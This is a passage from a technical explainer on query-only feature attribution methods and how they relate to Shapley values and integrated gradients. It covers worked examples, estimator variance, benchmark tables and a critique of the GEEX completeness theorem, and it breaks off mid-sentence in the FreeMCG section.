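# Feature attribution with query-only access and its relation to Shapley values

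## Feature attribution, query access and the Shapley value

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Each method gives every input feature (such as an entry on a form, a pixel, or a word) a score for its contribution to that output. The score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Many of these methods compute the scores from gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, which are normally available only to someone who has the model itself. Many people who need an explanation can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs.

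The best-known scoring rule for people who can only query a model comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. It can be computed from the model's outputs alone, but it requires a great many of them. Gradient-based scores take far less computation, and one of the main gradient methods also derives from Shapley's work, with Robert Aumann. There are fairly precise answers to whether queries alone can produce gradient-based scores and whether those scores then equal the Shapley value.

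### Splitting an output among features

A lender's credit model might be a function $f$ that takes $d$ numbers about an applicant (income, existing debt, years in the current job) and returns the estimated probability of repayment. If the lender turns down an applicant whose file is the vector $x$, the applicant may ask which entries were responsible. The literature calls the input whose output needs explaining, here $x$, the explicand. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, count the adverse-action notices of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act among the growing regulatory calls for explanations.

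Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people assign blame by implicitly comparing what happened with a case in which the suspected cause was absent. They therefore define attribution relative to a second input, the baseline $x'$, which represents the absence of the features. For an image classifier, the baseline is often a black picture. A credit file has no equally obvious baseline, and the choice changes what the attribution measures. For a refused loan, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) suggest in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then receive zero attribution, and the explanation depends entirely on features the applicant can change.

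Once both inputs are fixed, the task is to find numbers $a_1,\dots,a_d$ such that

$$a_1+\dots+a_d=f(x)-f(x').$$

This property is called completeness, or efficiency in game theory. If the applicant's file yields 0.4 and the baseline yields 0.7, the scores must add up to −0.3, so a score of −0.2 for debt means debt accounts for two thirds of the shortfall. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the general point that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score.

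For a linear model $f(x)=b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_dx_d$, attribution is fairly uncontroversial. Feature $i$ gets $b_i(x_i-x_i')$, and these amounts add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. For a non-linear model, replacing $b_i$ with the slope at the explicand can give badly wrong attributions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm's bill for an imported part, which is quantity times unit price times exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so the bill rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the end point gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5, about 50% more than the actual increase.

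The slope at the explicand can also be zero for a feature that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. With baseline 0 and explicand 2, the output increases by 1 and the increase can only be due to the one feature, yet the slope at 2 is zero and so is the score. To satisfy completeness, a method has to evaluate the model at some point other than the explicand.

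### What query-only access allows and forbids

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) sorts attribution methods by the access to the model they assume. With white-box access, the explainer (the person or program producing the explanation) can read the model's weights, activations or exact gradients. With query-only access, also called black-box access, the explainer can only submit inputs and read outputs.

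A hosted image classifier is a simple example of query-only access. A company runs the model on its own servers, and a user uploads a picture and gets back a score for "dog". The company keeps the weights private, often for safety or security. The user can still grey out the dog's head, add noise, or paste the dog onto a black background, then upload the edited picture and see how the score changes. But the user cannot get the derivative of the score with respect to a pixel or trace a signal through the layers. Every upload takes time and may cost money, so there is also a query budget, which limits the number of model calls one explanation can use. *GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) describes query access as "a restrictive yet more practical" assumption, which seems fair.

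Suppose the lender's credit model is an ensemble of decision trees. Its output is a step function of the inputs, flat almost everywhere with jumps in between, so even an auditor with the full code would find no useful gradient. Sundararajan and Najmi note that this rules out the standard gradient method for such models. Queries work on trees just as they do on networks. An explainer that relies only on queries therefore loses information about some models but can handle others that the gradient method can't.

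Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same scores, even if their weights differ. They call this requirement implementation invariance, and show that two well-known methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it because their rules for passing scores backwards through the layers depend on how the network is wired. A query-only explainer uses only the network's outputs, so it satisfies the requirement as long as it puts the same queries to both networks.

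Query-only access limits the precision of feature attribution. Cai and Wunder concede that queries make it hard to derive fine-grained explanations when the input has many dimensions, as images do. This problem can be severe for the Shapley value.

### The value function and the Shapley value

Shapley's rule divides credit among players based on what every possible group of them would achieve. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. Given the profit for every possible set of employees, the rule can be used to calculate how much each one should be paid.

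A model is not a game of this kind. It takes a full vector of numbers and has no setting for "income did not turn up". Someone has to decide what an absent feature is, and the simplest decision is to give it its baseline value. Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ features. A coalition $S$ is a set of features to keep, and the value function is

$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S}),$$

the model's output when the features in $S$ have their values from the explicand and all others have their values from the baseline. Each $v(S)$ costs one query. The two extremes are familiar: $v(\emptyset)=f(x')$ and $v(N)=f(x)$. The rest are hybrids, such as an applicant with this applicant's income and the baseline's debt.

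Other ways of removing a feature, such as averaging the output over many replacement values, generally lead to different scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$: how much the output moves when $i$ joins. This number usually depends on $S$. A high income may do a lot for an applicant with moderate debts and nothing for one whose debts are hopeless. The Shapley value averages over the possibilities:

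$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

If we start from the baseline and switch the $d$ features to their explicand values one at a time in a random order, the weight on $S$ in the formula is the probability that the features switched before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. So $\phi_i$ is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ averaged over all $d!$ orders.

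What recommends this average over any other is a uniqueness theorem. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for every value function:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, which here is $f(x)-f(x')$.
- Symmetry: if two features make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither, they get the same score.
- Linearity: if $v$ is a weighted sum of two value functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
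- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.

Textbooks count the axioms differently. Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's original list, which had three. The efficiency axiom in that list requires any group containing all the players that matter to share out exactly what it earns, which implies the dummy axiom.

The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because it establishes a unique fair division of $v$ only once $v$ is fixed and doesn't determine how to get $v$ from $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi object that researchers have cited the same uniqueness result to justify several different sets of scores for the same prediction, which in their view makes it meaningless as a reason to prefer any of them. For the baseline version, which they call Baseline Shapley, they prove a separate uniqueness theorem with axioms about $f$ itself. This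 theorem needs further conditions, including that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change its score.

### A worked example

A small function makes all of this concrete. Take three features and

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=2x_1+4x_2x_3^2,$$

with baseline $(0,0,0)$ and explicand $(1,1,1)$. The output is 0 at the baseline and 6 at the explicand, so there are 6 units to divide. Feature 1 acts alone. Features 2 and 3 do nothing unless both are present. An explainer who cannot see the formula needs eight queries to fill in the value function:

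| Coalition $S$ | Input sent to the model | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 4 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 6 |

Feature 1 adds 2 to the value of every coalition it joins. It raises the value from 0 to 2 when it joins the empty coalition, feature 2 alone or feature 3 alone, and from 4 to 6 when it joins features 2 and 3 together. Its average contribution is therefore 2, whatever the weights.

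Feature 2 adds nothing to the empty coalition or to {1}. It adds 4 to {3} and 4 to {1, 3}. With three features the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair, so

$$\phi_2=\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac16\cdot 0+\tfrac16\cdot 4+\tfrac13\cdot 4=2.$$

Averaging over the orders gives the same result more quickly. Feature 2 adds 4 when it comes after feature 3 and nothing when it comes before, and each happens in three of the six orders, so its average is 2. By the same argument, feature 3 also has a value of 2. The Shapley values are (2, 2, 2), which add up to 6.

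The square on $x_3$ has no effect on the scores. In every query, $x_3$ was either 0 or 1, and both numbers equal their own squares, so the function $2x_1+4x_2x_3$ would have produced the same table and the same scores. With this value function, the Shapley value depends only on the model's outputs at the corners of the box between baseline and explicand.

### Why exact computation takes up to $2^d$ queries

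Three features have $2^3=8$ coalitions, few enough that no approximation is needed. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) describes a case of the same size from banking practice, where splitting the gap between forecast and actual credit loss among three players takes eight quantities. The analyst has already computed two of them for other purposes, and the remaining arithmetic takes a second or two.

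The number of queries doubles with each added feature. Ten features need 1,024 queries and twenty need 1,048,576. With thirty features, one explanation would take more than three years at ten queries a second. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has $2^{10000}$ coalitions of pixels, a number with over three thousand digits.

An explainer that knows nothing about $f$ must query every coalition to compute exact Shapley values, no matter how it chooses its queries. Suppose it has queried every coalition but one. The missing $v(S)$ has a non-zero weight in every feature's Shapley value, so changing it would change all the scores, and the answers to the other queries do not determine it. Accepting approximate values does not always reduce the number of queries needed. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) compares a game whose Shapley values are all zero with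 one in which a hidden set of players has non-zero values. An estimate accurate to within any constant factor would have to distinguish the two, which requires enumerating the inputs when $v$ is a black box. Practical estimators sample coalitions or orders and provide weaker guarantees.

Knowing the type of model can remove the obstacle. For a linear model, the scores can be computed directly from the coefficients, and fast algorithms exist for trees. Marzouk and Bassan (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, find that the difficulty depends heavily on the type of model, the variant of the Shapley value and the assumed distribution of the data. But methods designed for one type of model are of little use to someone with only query access, who does not know whether the model is a tree or a network.

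### Path methods and integrated gradients

White-box methods have a much cheaper way to satisfy completeness. They leave the corners of the box alone and follow a curve through it. Let $\gamma(t)$ be a path that starts at the baseline when $t=0$ and arrives at the explicand when $t=1$. At each moment the output changes at a rate that is a sum of $d$ terms, one per feature: the slope of $f$ in that feature times the speed at which the feature is moving. A path method credits each feature with its own term and adds up the credits along the way:

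$$a_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

Since the terms make up the whole rate of change, the scores make up the whole change, $f(x)-f(x')$. Different paths can divide it differently. Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, uses the straight line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

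"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues for the straight-line path on the grounds that it is the simplest path and the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

IG avoids both of the earlier failures. In the network that flattens out at $x=1$, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 1/2 and the score is $2\cdot\frac12=1$, which is correct. For the import bill, IG attributes about 8.6 to the quantity, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86.

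In practice, IG approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line usually bring the total to within 5% of the right answer, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. One gradient computation in a neural network gives the slopes for all $d$ features at once, so the amount of computation does not double with each added feature, as it does for exact Shapley values. Because IG needs a gradient at every point, it requires a differentiable model and white-box access to it.

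The formula is older than deep learning. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. Economists later used it to share costs. According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), Billera, Heath and Raanan were the first to apply it, in 1978, to set telephone rates that would divide the cost of the service fairly among its users. Samet and Tauman report in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (1982) that Cornell University adopted the scheme for its internal phone bills.

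In their setting a producer makes quantities $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$ of several goods at a joint cost $F(\alpha)$. The Aumann-Shapley price of one unit of good $i$ is

$$P_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(t\alpha)\,dt.$$

Samet and Tauman explain the Aumann-Shapley price by imagining that production grows from nothing to $\alpha$ with all goods in fixed proportion. Each small batch of good $i$ is charged at the good's marginal cost at that moment, and the price is the average of those charges. Good $i$'s share of the total cost is this price times the quantity $\alpha_i$. This share has the same formula as the IG score of feature $i$ for the model $F$, the explicand $\alpha$ and a baseline of zero.

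Sundararajan and Najmi explain why Shapley's name belongs on this formula. They cut each feature's move from baseline to explicand into $m$ equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and compute the ordinary Shapley value of this larger game. A random order mixes steps from all the features, and as $m$ grows, nearly every order keeps the features moving roughly in proportion, close to the straight line from baseline to explicand. For a smooth $f$, the limit is IG. IG is therefore the Shapley value of a game with infinitely many tiny players, whereas the ordinary Shapley value has $d$ players that each jump from baseline to explicand all at once.

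In the running example, IG gives 2, 4/3 and 8/3, while the Shapley values are 2, 2 and 2. Both sets add up to 6, so completeness does not distinguish them. An explainer who has only query access and wants to use a path method because it takes little computation must therefore work out how to obtain gradients from a model that returns only outputs, and which quantity the integral of those gradients measures.

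## Estimating gradients by querying the model at perturbed inputs

The most direct way to estimate a gradient from a model that returns only outputs is to change one feature slightly, query the model again, and divide the change in the output by the change in the feature. This requires a query for each feature, so it is practical for a handful of features but not for an image. Adding random noise to all the features at once gives a cruder estimate but can require far fewer queries. Averaging such estimates along the line from baseline to explicand produces something close to integrated gradients. The result differs from integrated gradients because the noisy queries estimate gradients of a smoothed version of the model, and the smoothing can be large.

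### Finite differences

Let $e_i$ be the vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $h$ be a small step. The forward difference is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\approx\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x)}{h}.$$

The query at $x$ can be reused for every feature, so a full gradient takes $d+1$ queries. The central difference instead divides $f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)$ by $2h$. It takes $2d$ queries and tends to be more accurate.

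The step can be too small as well as too large. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, assume that the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and that every output may be off by up to $\eta$. The error of the forward-difference gradient is then at most

$$\sqrt d\left(\frac{Lh}{2}+\frac{2\eta}{h}\right),$$

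which is smallest at $h=2\sqrt{\eta/L}$. Suppose an online service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so that $\eta=0.005$. With a step of 0.01, every quotient is a whole number, and a true slope of 0.3 comes out as either 0 or 1. If $L=1$, the best step is about 0.14.

*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) uses forward differences on an XGBoost classifier, an ensemble of decision trees that estimates how likely a gate in a chip design is to belong to a malicious circuit. The classifier has five features, so each explanation needs five extra queries, with a step of 0.01. An explanation took 0.16 milliseconds, compared with 1.10 milliseconds for SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. It's less clear how useful the faster explanations are, because a tree ensemble's output changes only in jumps. The difference is zero unless a tree's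 threshold lies within 0.01 of the feature's value, and if one does, dividing by the step multiplies the jump by 100.

The method needs too many queries to be practical for images. Inception V3, a standard image classifier, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. One forward-difference gradient would need 268,204 queries, and integrated gradients with only 20 points on the path would need more than five million.

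### The score-function estimator

The alternative is to disturb all the features together. Let $\varepsilon$ be a vector of independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and send the model $z=x+\varepsilon$. The average output over many such queries is

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E[f(x+\varepsilon)]=\int f(z)\,\pi(z\mid x)\,dz,$$

where $\pi(z\mid x)$ is the probability density of the query. In the integral, $x$ appears only in the density. The explainer chose that density and knows its formula, so differentiating it requires no access to the model:

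$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\int f(z)\,\nabla_x\pi(z\mid x)\,dz=\mathbb E\bigl[f(z)\,\nabla_x\log\pi(z\mid x)\bigr].$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the integral back into an average over queries. For Gaussian noise, $\nabla_x\log\pi(z\mid x)=\varepsilon/\sigma^2$. With $n$ queries, the estimate is therefore

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)\approx\frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^n f(x+\varepsilon^{(k)})\,\varepsilon^{(k)}.$$

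The score-function estimator is named after the score, which is the statistical term for the derivative of a log-density and is unrelated to attribution scores. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, lists two other common names, the likelihood-ratio method and REINFORCE. If outputs tend to be higher when feature $i$'s noise is positive, the products $f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon_i$ average above zero and the estimated slope is positive. Every query contributes to the estimates for all $d$ features. The model doesn't need to be differentiable, since the method differentiates only the density.

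The weakness of this estimator is its high variance. For example, the one-feature model $f(x)=10+x$ has a slope of 1. At $x=0$ with $\sigma=1$, a query with $\varepsilon=0.5$ returns 10.5 and contributes $10.5\times0.5=5.25$ to the average, while a query with $\varepsilon=-0.5$ returns 9.5 and contributes $9.5\times(-0.5)=-4.75$. The contributions have a variance of 102, and 100 of that comes from the constant 10, which does not affect the slope.

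Mirrored sampling removes the constant by always using $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ as a pair. The average contribution of the pair is

$$\frac{f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x-\varepsilon)}{2\sigma^2}\,\varepsilon.$$

In the example this is $(5.25-4.75)/2=0.25$, or $\varepsilon^2$. Its variance is 2, whereas the average of two independent queries has a variance of 51. Mirroring cancels every part of $f$ that is the same on both sides of $x$, including symmetric curvature. Mirroring helps when that part dominates, as it usually does when the noise is small and the output is far from zero. For a steep linear function that passes through zero at $x$, mirroring does worse than independent queries, because there is nothing to cancel and the pair yields only one independent sample.

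Another remedy is to subtract a constant, such as $f(x)$, from every output before multiplying by the score. The survey shows that this does not bias the estimate, because the score averages to zero and so does any constant multiple of it. This multiple is the simplest case of a control variate, a quantity with a known mean that an estimator subtracts to reduce its variance.

Neither trick removes the effect of dimension. Because all the features move at once, the effects of the other features add noise to the estimate for feature $i$. For a linear model with slopes $g_1,\dots,g_d$, the variance of one mirrored pair's estimate of $g_i$ is $g_1^2+\dots+g_d^2$ plus another $g_i^2$, so a weak feature among many strong ones is hard to measure. Berahas and colleagues compared how many queries each method needs to estimate a gradient to a given accuracy. Finite differences need about $d$, while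 their bound for Gaussian noise guarantees an error below half the gradient's length, with 90% probability, only after more than $1{,}400\,d$ queries. That many queries are sufficient and probably more than necessary, but they also show that the necessary number grows in proportion to $d$, and in their simulations it was well above what finite differences need. They conclude that random directions offer no advantage for standard optimisation algorithms.

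A path attribution method needs an average of gradients along a line, not an accurate gradient at any single point. Finite differences use $d+1$ queries at each point before moving to the next. With noisy queries, the explainer can place each query anywhere on the line and stop whenever it reaches its query limit.

### GEEX: noisy queries along the path

An estimated gradient at the explicand fails where the model's output has levelled off, just as an exact one does, and adding noise to the input hardly helps. Cai and Wunder illustrate this with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With $\sigma=1$, nearly all the queries around $x=6$ land between 3 and 9, where the curve stays above 0.95. The estimate has to include queries at inputs where the output is still changing.

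Their method, GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation), takes the straight path of integrated gradients and replaces the exact gradient with the score-function estimate. In its first form, it places $s$ points on the line between baseline and explicand and makes $n$ noisy queries at each. That leaves the user with an awkward choice, since a budget of 5,000 could go on 500 points with ten queries each or on ten points with 500 each, and the best split depends on the model. The final form avoids the choice by giving every query its own position:

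1. Draw the noise vectors $\varepsilon^{(1)},\dots,\varepsilon^{(n)}$ in mirrored pairs and compute the weights $\varepsilon^{(k)}/\sigma^2$.
2. For each noise vector, draw a position $\alpha_k$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Query the model at $x'+\alpha_k(x-x')+\varepsilon^{(k)}$.
4. Multiply each output by its weights, average over all the queries, and multiply the average for feature $i$ by $x_i-x_i'$.

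The score of feature $i$ is thus

$$a_i=\frac{x_i-x_i'}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^n f\bigl(x'+\alpha_k(x-x')+\varepsilon^{(k)}\bigr)\,\varepsilon_i^{(k)}.$$

The weights depend only on the noise, so the explainer can prepare a set of noise vectors once and reuse it for every explicand and baseline. This makes it practical to put more effort into choosing good noise, for example by mirrored sampling, which takes little computation.

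Where $f$ is nearly linear along a stretch of the path, its gradient is nearly constant, so queries at different positions on that stretch all estimate the same gradient. One query per position is therefore enough, even though a single query gives a poor estimate on its own. Cai and Wunder prove that $m$ such queries are together as precise as $m$ queries at some single point of the stretch. Choosing the positions at random also avoids the error of a fixed grid, because the expected value of the averaged estimates equals the path integral for any number of queries. In an example with a sigmoid and a baseline of −3, the scores from random positions nearly match the feature's true contribution, while the same number of queries on a fixed grid leaves a visible error.

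For large images, GEEX blurs the noise so that neighbouring pixels change together. Blurred noise is more likely to hide an edge or a texture, which independent noise on single pixels rarely does, and so more likely to change the classifier's output. However, blurring makes the noise entries dependent, while the derivation assumes they are independent. If the explainer keeps the weights $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$, the average estimate becomes a gradient blurred over neighbouring pixels. Cai and Wunder acknowledge a trade-off between usefulness and correctness, and recommend blurring only for inputs with many dimensions.

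### How GEEX compares with other methods

Cai and Wunder's 2024 test used three image datasets. MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing) contain greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and a small convolutional network classified each. Inception V3 classified the colour photographs in ImageNet. Each query-only method had 5,000 queries per explanation. GEEX used noise with $\sigma=1.0$ on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and $\sigma=0.3$ on ImageNet. The baseline was a black image for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a blurred copy of the photograph for ImageNet.

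Cai and Wunder judged the scores by deletion. They removed pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and recorded how far the classifier's confidence fell. If $x^{(j)}$ is the image without its top $j$ pixels, the normalised area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac1l\sum_{j=1}^{l}\left(1-\frac{f(x^{(j)})}{f(x)}\right).$$

Higher is better. "Removing" a pixel meant giving it either its baseline value or a random Gaussian value.

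The baselines with white-box access were IG and SmoothGrad, which averages the true gradient over noisy copies of the image. The test also included two established query-only methods, RISE and LIME, which switch off parts of the image at random. The remaining baselines were a random deletion order and the raw score-function estimate at the explicand, with no path.

| Method | MNIST, baseline | MNIST, Gaussian | Fashion-MNIST, baseline | Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian | ImageNet, baseline | ImageNet, Gaussian |
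|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG (white-box) | 0.9434 | 0.9415 | 0.9275 | 0.9219 | 0.8805 | 0.9155 |
| SmoothGrad (white-box) | 0.8838 | 0.8452 | 0.8399 | 0.8341 | 0.3781 | 0.8557 |
| GEEX | 0.9466 | 0.9486 | 0.9350 | 0.9362 | 0.7952 | 0.9058 |
| RISE | 0.9101 | 0.8896 | 0.8931 | 0.8708 | 0.7659 | 0.8699 |
| LIME | 0.8653 | 0.8692 | 0.8167 | 0.8085 | 0.6928 | 0.8837 |
| Raw estimate | 0.8833 | 0.8519 | 0.8379 | 0.8341 | 0.3806 | 0.7289 |
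| Random order | 0.3085 | 0.3695 | 0.3567 | 0.4293 | 0.4003 | 0.7434 |

GEEX beats the other query-only methods in all six columns. It also beats IG on the small images, by 0.003 to 0.014, but falls behind it on ImageNet, by 0.085 with baseline replacement and 0.010 with Gaussian replacement. The table has no error bars, so the smallest of these gaps may be due to chance. The last column is also a weak test, because replacing pixels with noise in a random order already scores 0.74.

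The raw estimate's poor results show how much the path matters. On ImageNet, it does worse than a random order under both kinds of replacement, and SmoothGrad does worse than a random order under one. The two rows are nearly identical in the first five columns, as the mathematics predicts. The score-function estimator's average is the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input, which is what SmoothGrad computes. The estimator therefore seems to be working, but the averaged gradient is a bad attribution when the classifier is saturated.

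GEEX only estimates gradients, yet it beats IG, which computes them exactly. Cai and Wunder attribute this to IG approximating its integral with a few widely spaced gradients, while GEEX covers the path densely with queries that take little compute. This may be part of the reason, but if it were the only one, IG would catch up when given more points, and extra gradients take little compute on a network this small. The noise may also contribute. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, noise with $\sigma=1.0$ is as wide as the whole range from black to white. GEEX then measures how the output responds to large changes in a pixel, as a deletion test does. A comparison with IG averaged over equally noisy copies of the image would settle whether the noise matters. Cai and Wunder mention that SmoothGrad can be combined with other gradient methods, but they do not include this combination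 among the competitors.

The ImageNet result has a simpler explanation, which is that 5,000 queries are too few for such large images. They amount to more than six per pixel for a small grey image of 784 pixels, but only about one for every 54 input numbers for an ImageNet photograph, so the variance from all the other pixels makes the estimate unreliable. Cai and Wunder found that GEEX's score rises towards IG's as the number of queries grows.

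### What the scores add up to

Cai and Wunder state as a theorem that GEEX satisfies completeness, meaning that with enough queries the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. This is false in general because the estimator is unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed function $f_\sigma$, which usually differs from the gradient of $f$.

Take $f(x)=x^3$ with a single feature. Averaging over the noise gives

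$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E[(x+\varepsilon)^3]=x^3+3\sigma^2x,$$

so the expected estimate of the slope is $3x^2+3\sigma^2$ instead of $3x^2$. With baseline 0, explicand 1 and $\sigma=1$, the score tends to

$$\int_0^1(3\alpha^2+3)\,d\alpha=4,$$

although $f$ rises by only 1. More queries bring the score closer to 4.

The proof goes wrong in its treatment of curvature. It expands the output as $f(x+\varepsilon)=f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\varepsilon+R(\varepsilon)$ and correctly shows that the first term contributes nothing on average and the second contributes the gradient. For the remainder, it assumes bounds of the form

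$$c^-\|\varepsilon\|^2\le R(\varepsilon)\le c^+\|\varepsilon\|^2,$$

and multiplies all three parts by the score, which is $\varepsilon_i/\sigma^2$ for Gaussian noise. The two outer parts then average to zero by symmetry, and the proof concludes that the middle part does too. But $\varepsilon_i$ is negative half the time, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so the outer parts no longer enclose the middle one.

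The function $f(x)=x|x|$ shows the failure at $x=0$. Its slope there is zero, and its remainder is $\varepsilon|\varepsilon|$, which lies between $-\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon^2$ as the proof requires. Multiplying the remainder by $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$ gives $|\varepsilon|^3/\sigma^2$, which is never negative and averages about $1.6\sigma$.

The correct version of the theorem is that the scores add up to $f_\sigma(x)-f_\sigma(x')$. For linear and quadratic functions this equals $f(x)-f(x')$, because smoothing a quadratic only adds a constant. Classifiers are neither, and because their outputs stay between 0 and 1, the scores often add up to less than $f(x)-f(x')$. For example, if a one-pixel classifier's output jumps from 0 to 1 when the pixel passes 0.5, the output rises by 1 between a baseline of 0 and an explicand of 1. GEEX's score tends to 0.38 with $\sigma=1.0$ and to 0.90 with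 $\sigma=0.3$.

The proof of another property, sensitivity, also fails because it relies on completeness. Sensitivity requires that if the baseline and explicand differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. For $f(x)=x^3-4x$, the output falls from 0 to −3 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, yet with $\sigma=1$ the GEEX score tends to zero. Linearity still holds. The dummy property does too, because smoothing can't make the output depend on a feature that the model ignores.

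This problem doesn't affect the AOPC table, which depends only on the order of the pixels, but it does matter when reading a score of 0.2 as a share of the output. An explainer can check for it by using two extra queries to compute $f(x)-f(x')$ and comparing the result with the sum of the scores. If they still disagree after many queries, smaller noise reduces the bias but increases the error from rounding in the outputs, as a small step does in finite differences.

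### Likelihood-ratio saliency

In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) derived the same Gaussian estimator under its other name, the likelihood-ratio method. Their first theorem correctly establishes that the estimate's average is the gradient averaged over the noise, and they acknowledge a bias that shrinks with $\sigma$. A saliency map shows attribution scores laid over the image, and any saliency method that uses gradients, including IG, can use the estimate in place of the exact gradient.

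The main addition is to put the noise in one randomly placed rectangle at a time and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Each query changes fewer pixels, so other pixels interfere less with each pixel's estimate. The proof that this reduces variance assumes that each pixel is perturbed as many times as it would be if the noise covered the whole image. If each rectangle covers a tenth of the image, this requires ten times as many queries.

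Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely the estimate matches the true gradient, which the GEEX test did not measure. They used cosine similarity, which is 100% for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0% for perpendicular ones. With noise on the whole image, the similarity was 7.8% after 1,000 queries, 11.4% after 10,000 and 20.5% after 100,000. Rectangles covering half the image gave 14.8%, and rectangles covering a tenth gave 38.5%.

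These figures are low, but the saliency maps did well. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers, IG with estimated gradients beat IG with exact gradients in every deletion and insertion test. (An insertion test adds the top-ranked pixels to a blank image and measures how quickly confidence rises.) For ResNet-18, estimated gradients gave a deletion score of 10.3, where lower is better, against 11.9 for exact gradients, and an insertion score of 64.8 against 62.2. Zhang and colleagues credit the smoothing effect of the noise. These results suggest that a good deletion score doesn't prove that a method has recovered the model's gradient.

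An attack on Google's Vision API, an image-labelling service that the researchers could only query, provides better evidence that the estimates carry information about the model. The researchers changed images in the direction of the estimated gradient, using at most 10,000 queries per image. At the largest permitted change, this altered the service's answer for 41 of 50 images, compared with 32 for the best competing attack. At the smallest, the counts were 25 and 14.

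### FreeMCG: keeping the perturbed images realistic

Adding Gaussian noise to a photograph makes it unrealistic, and a classifier's output on unrealistic images may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2024; published at the CVPR conference in 2025) addresses this with FreeMCG, a method that uses a diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to remove noise. FreeMCG adds noise of varying strength to copies of the explicand, and the diffusion model cleans each copy in a single step. The explainer then sends the results $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(K)}$, which are plausible variations on the original image, to the classifier.

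FreeMCG then computes how the inputs and outputs vary together:

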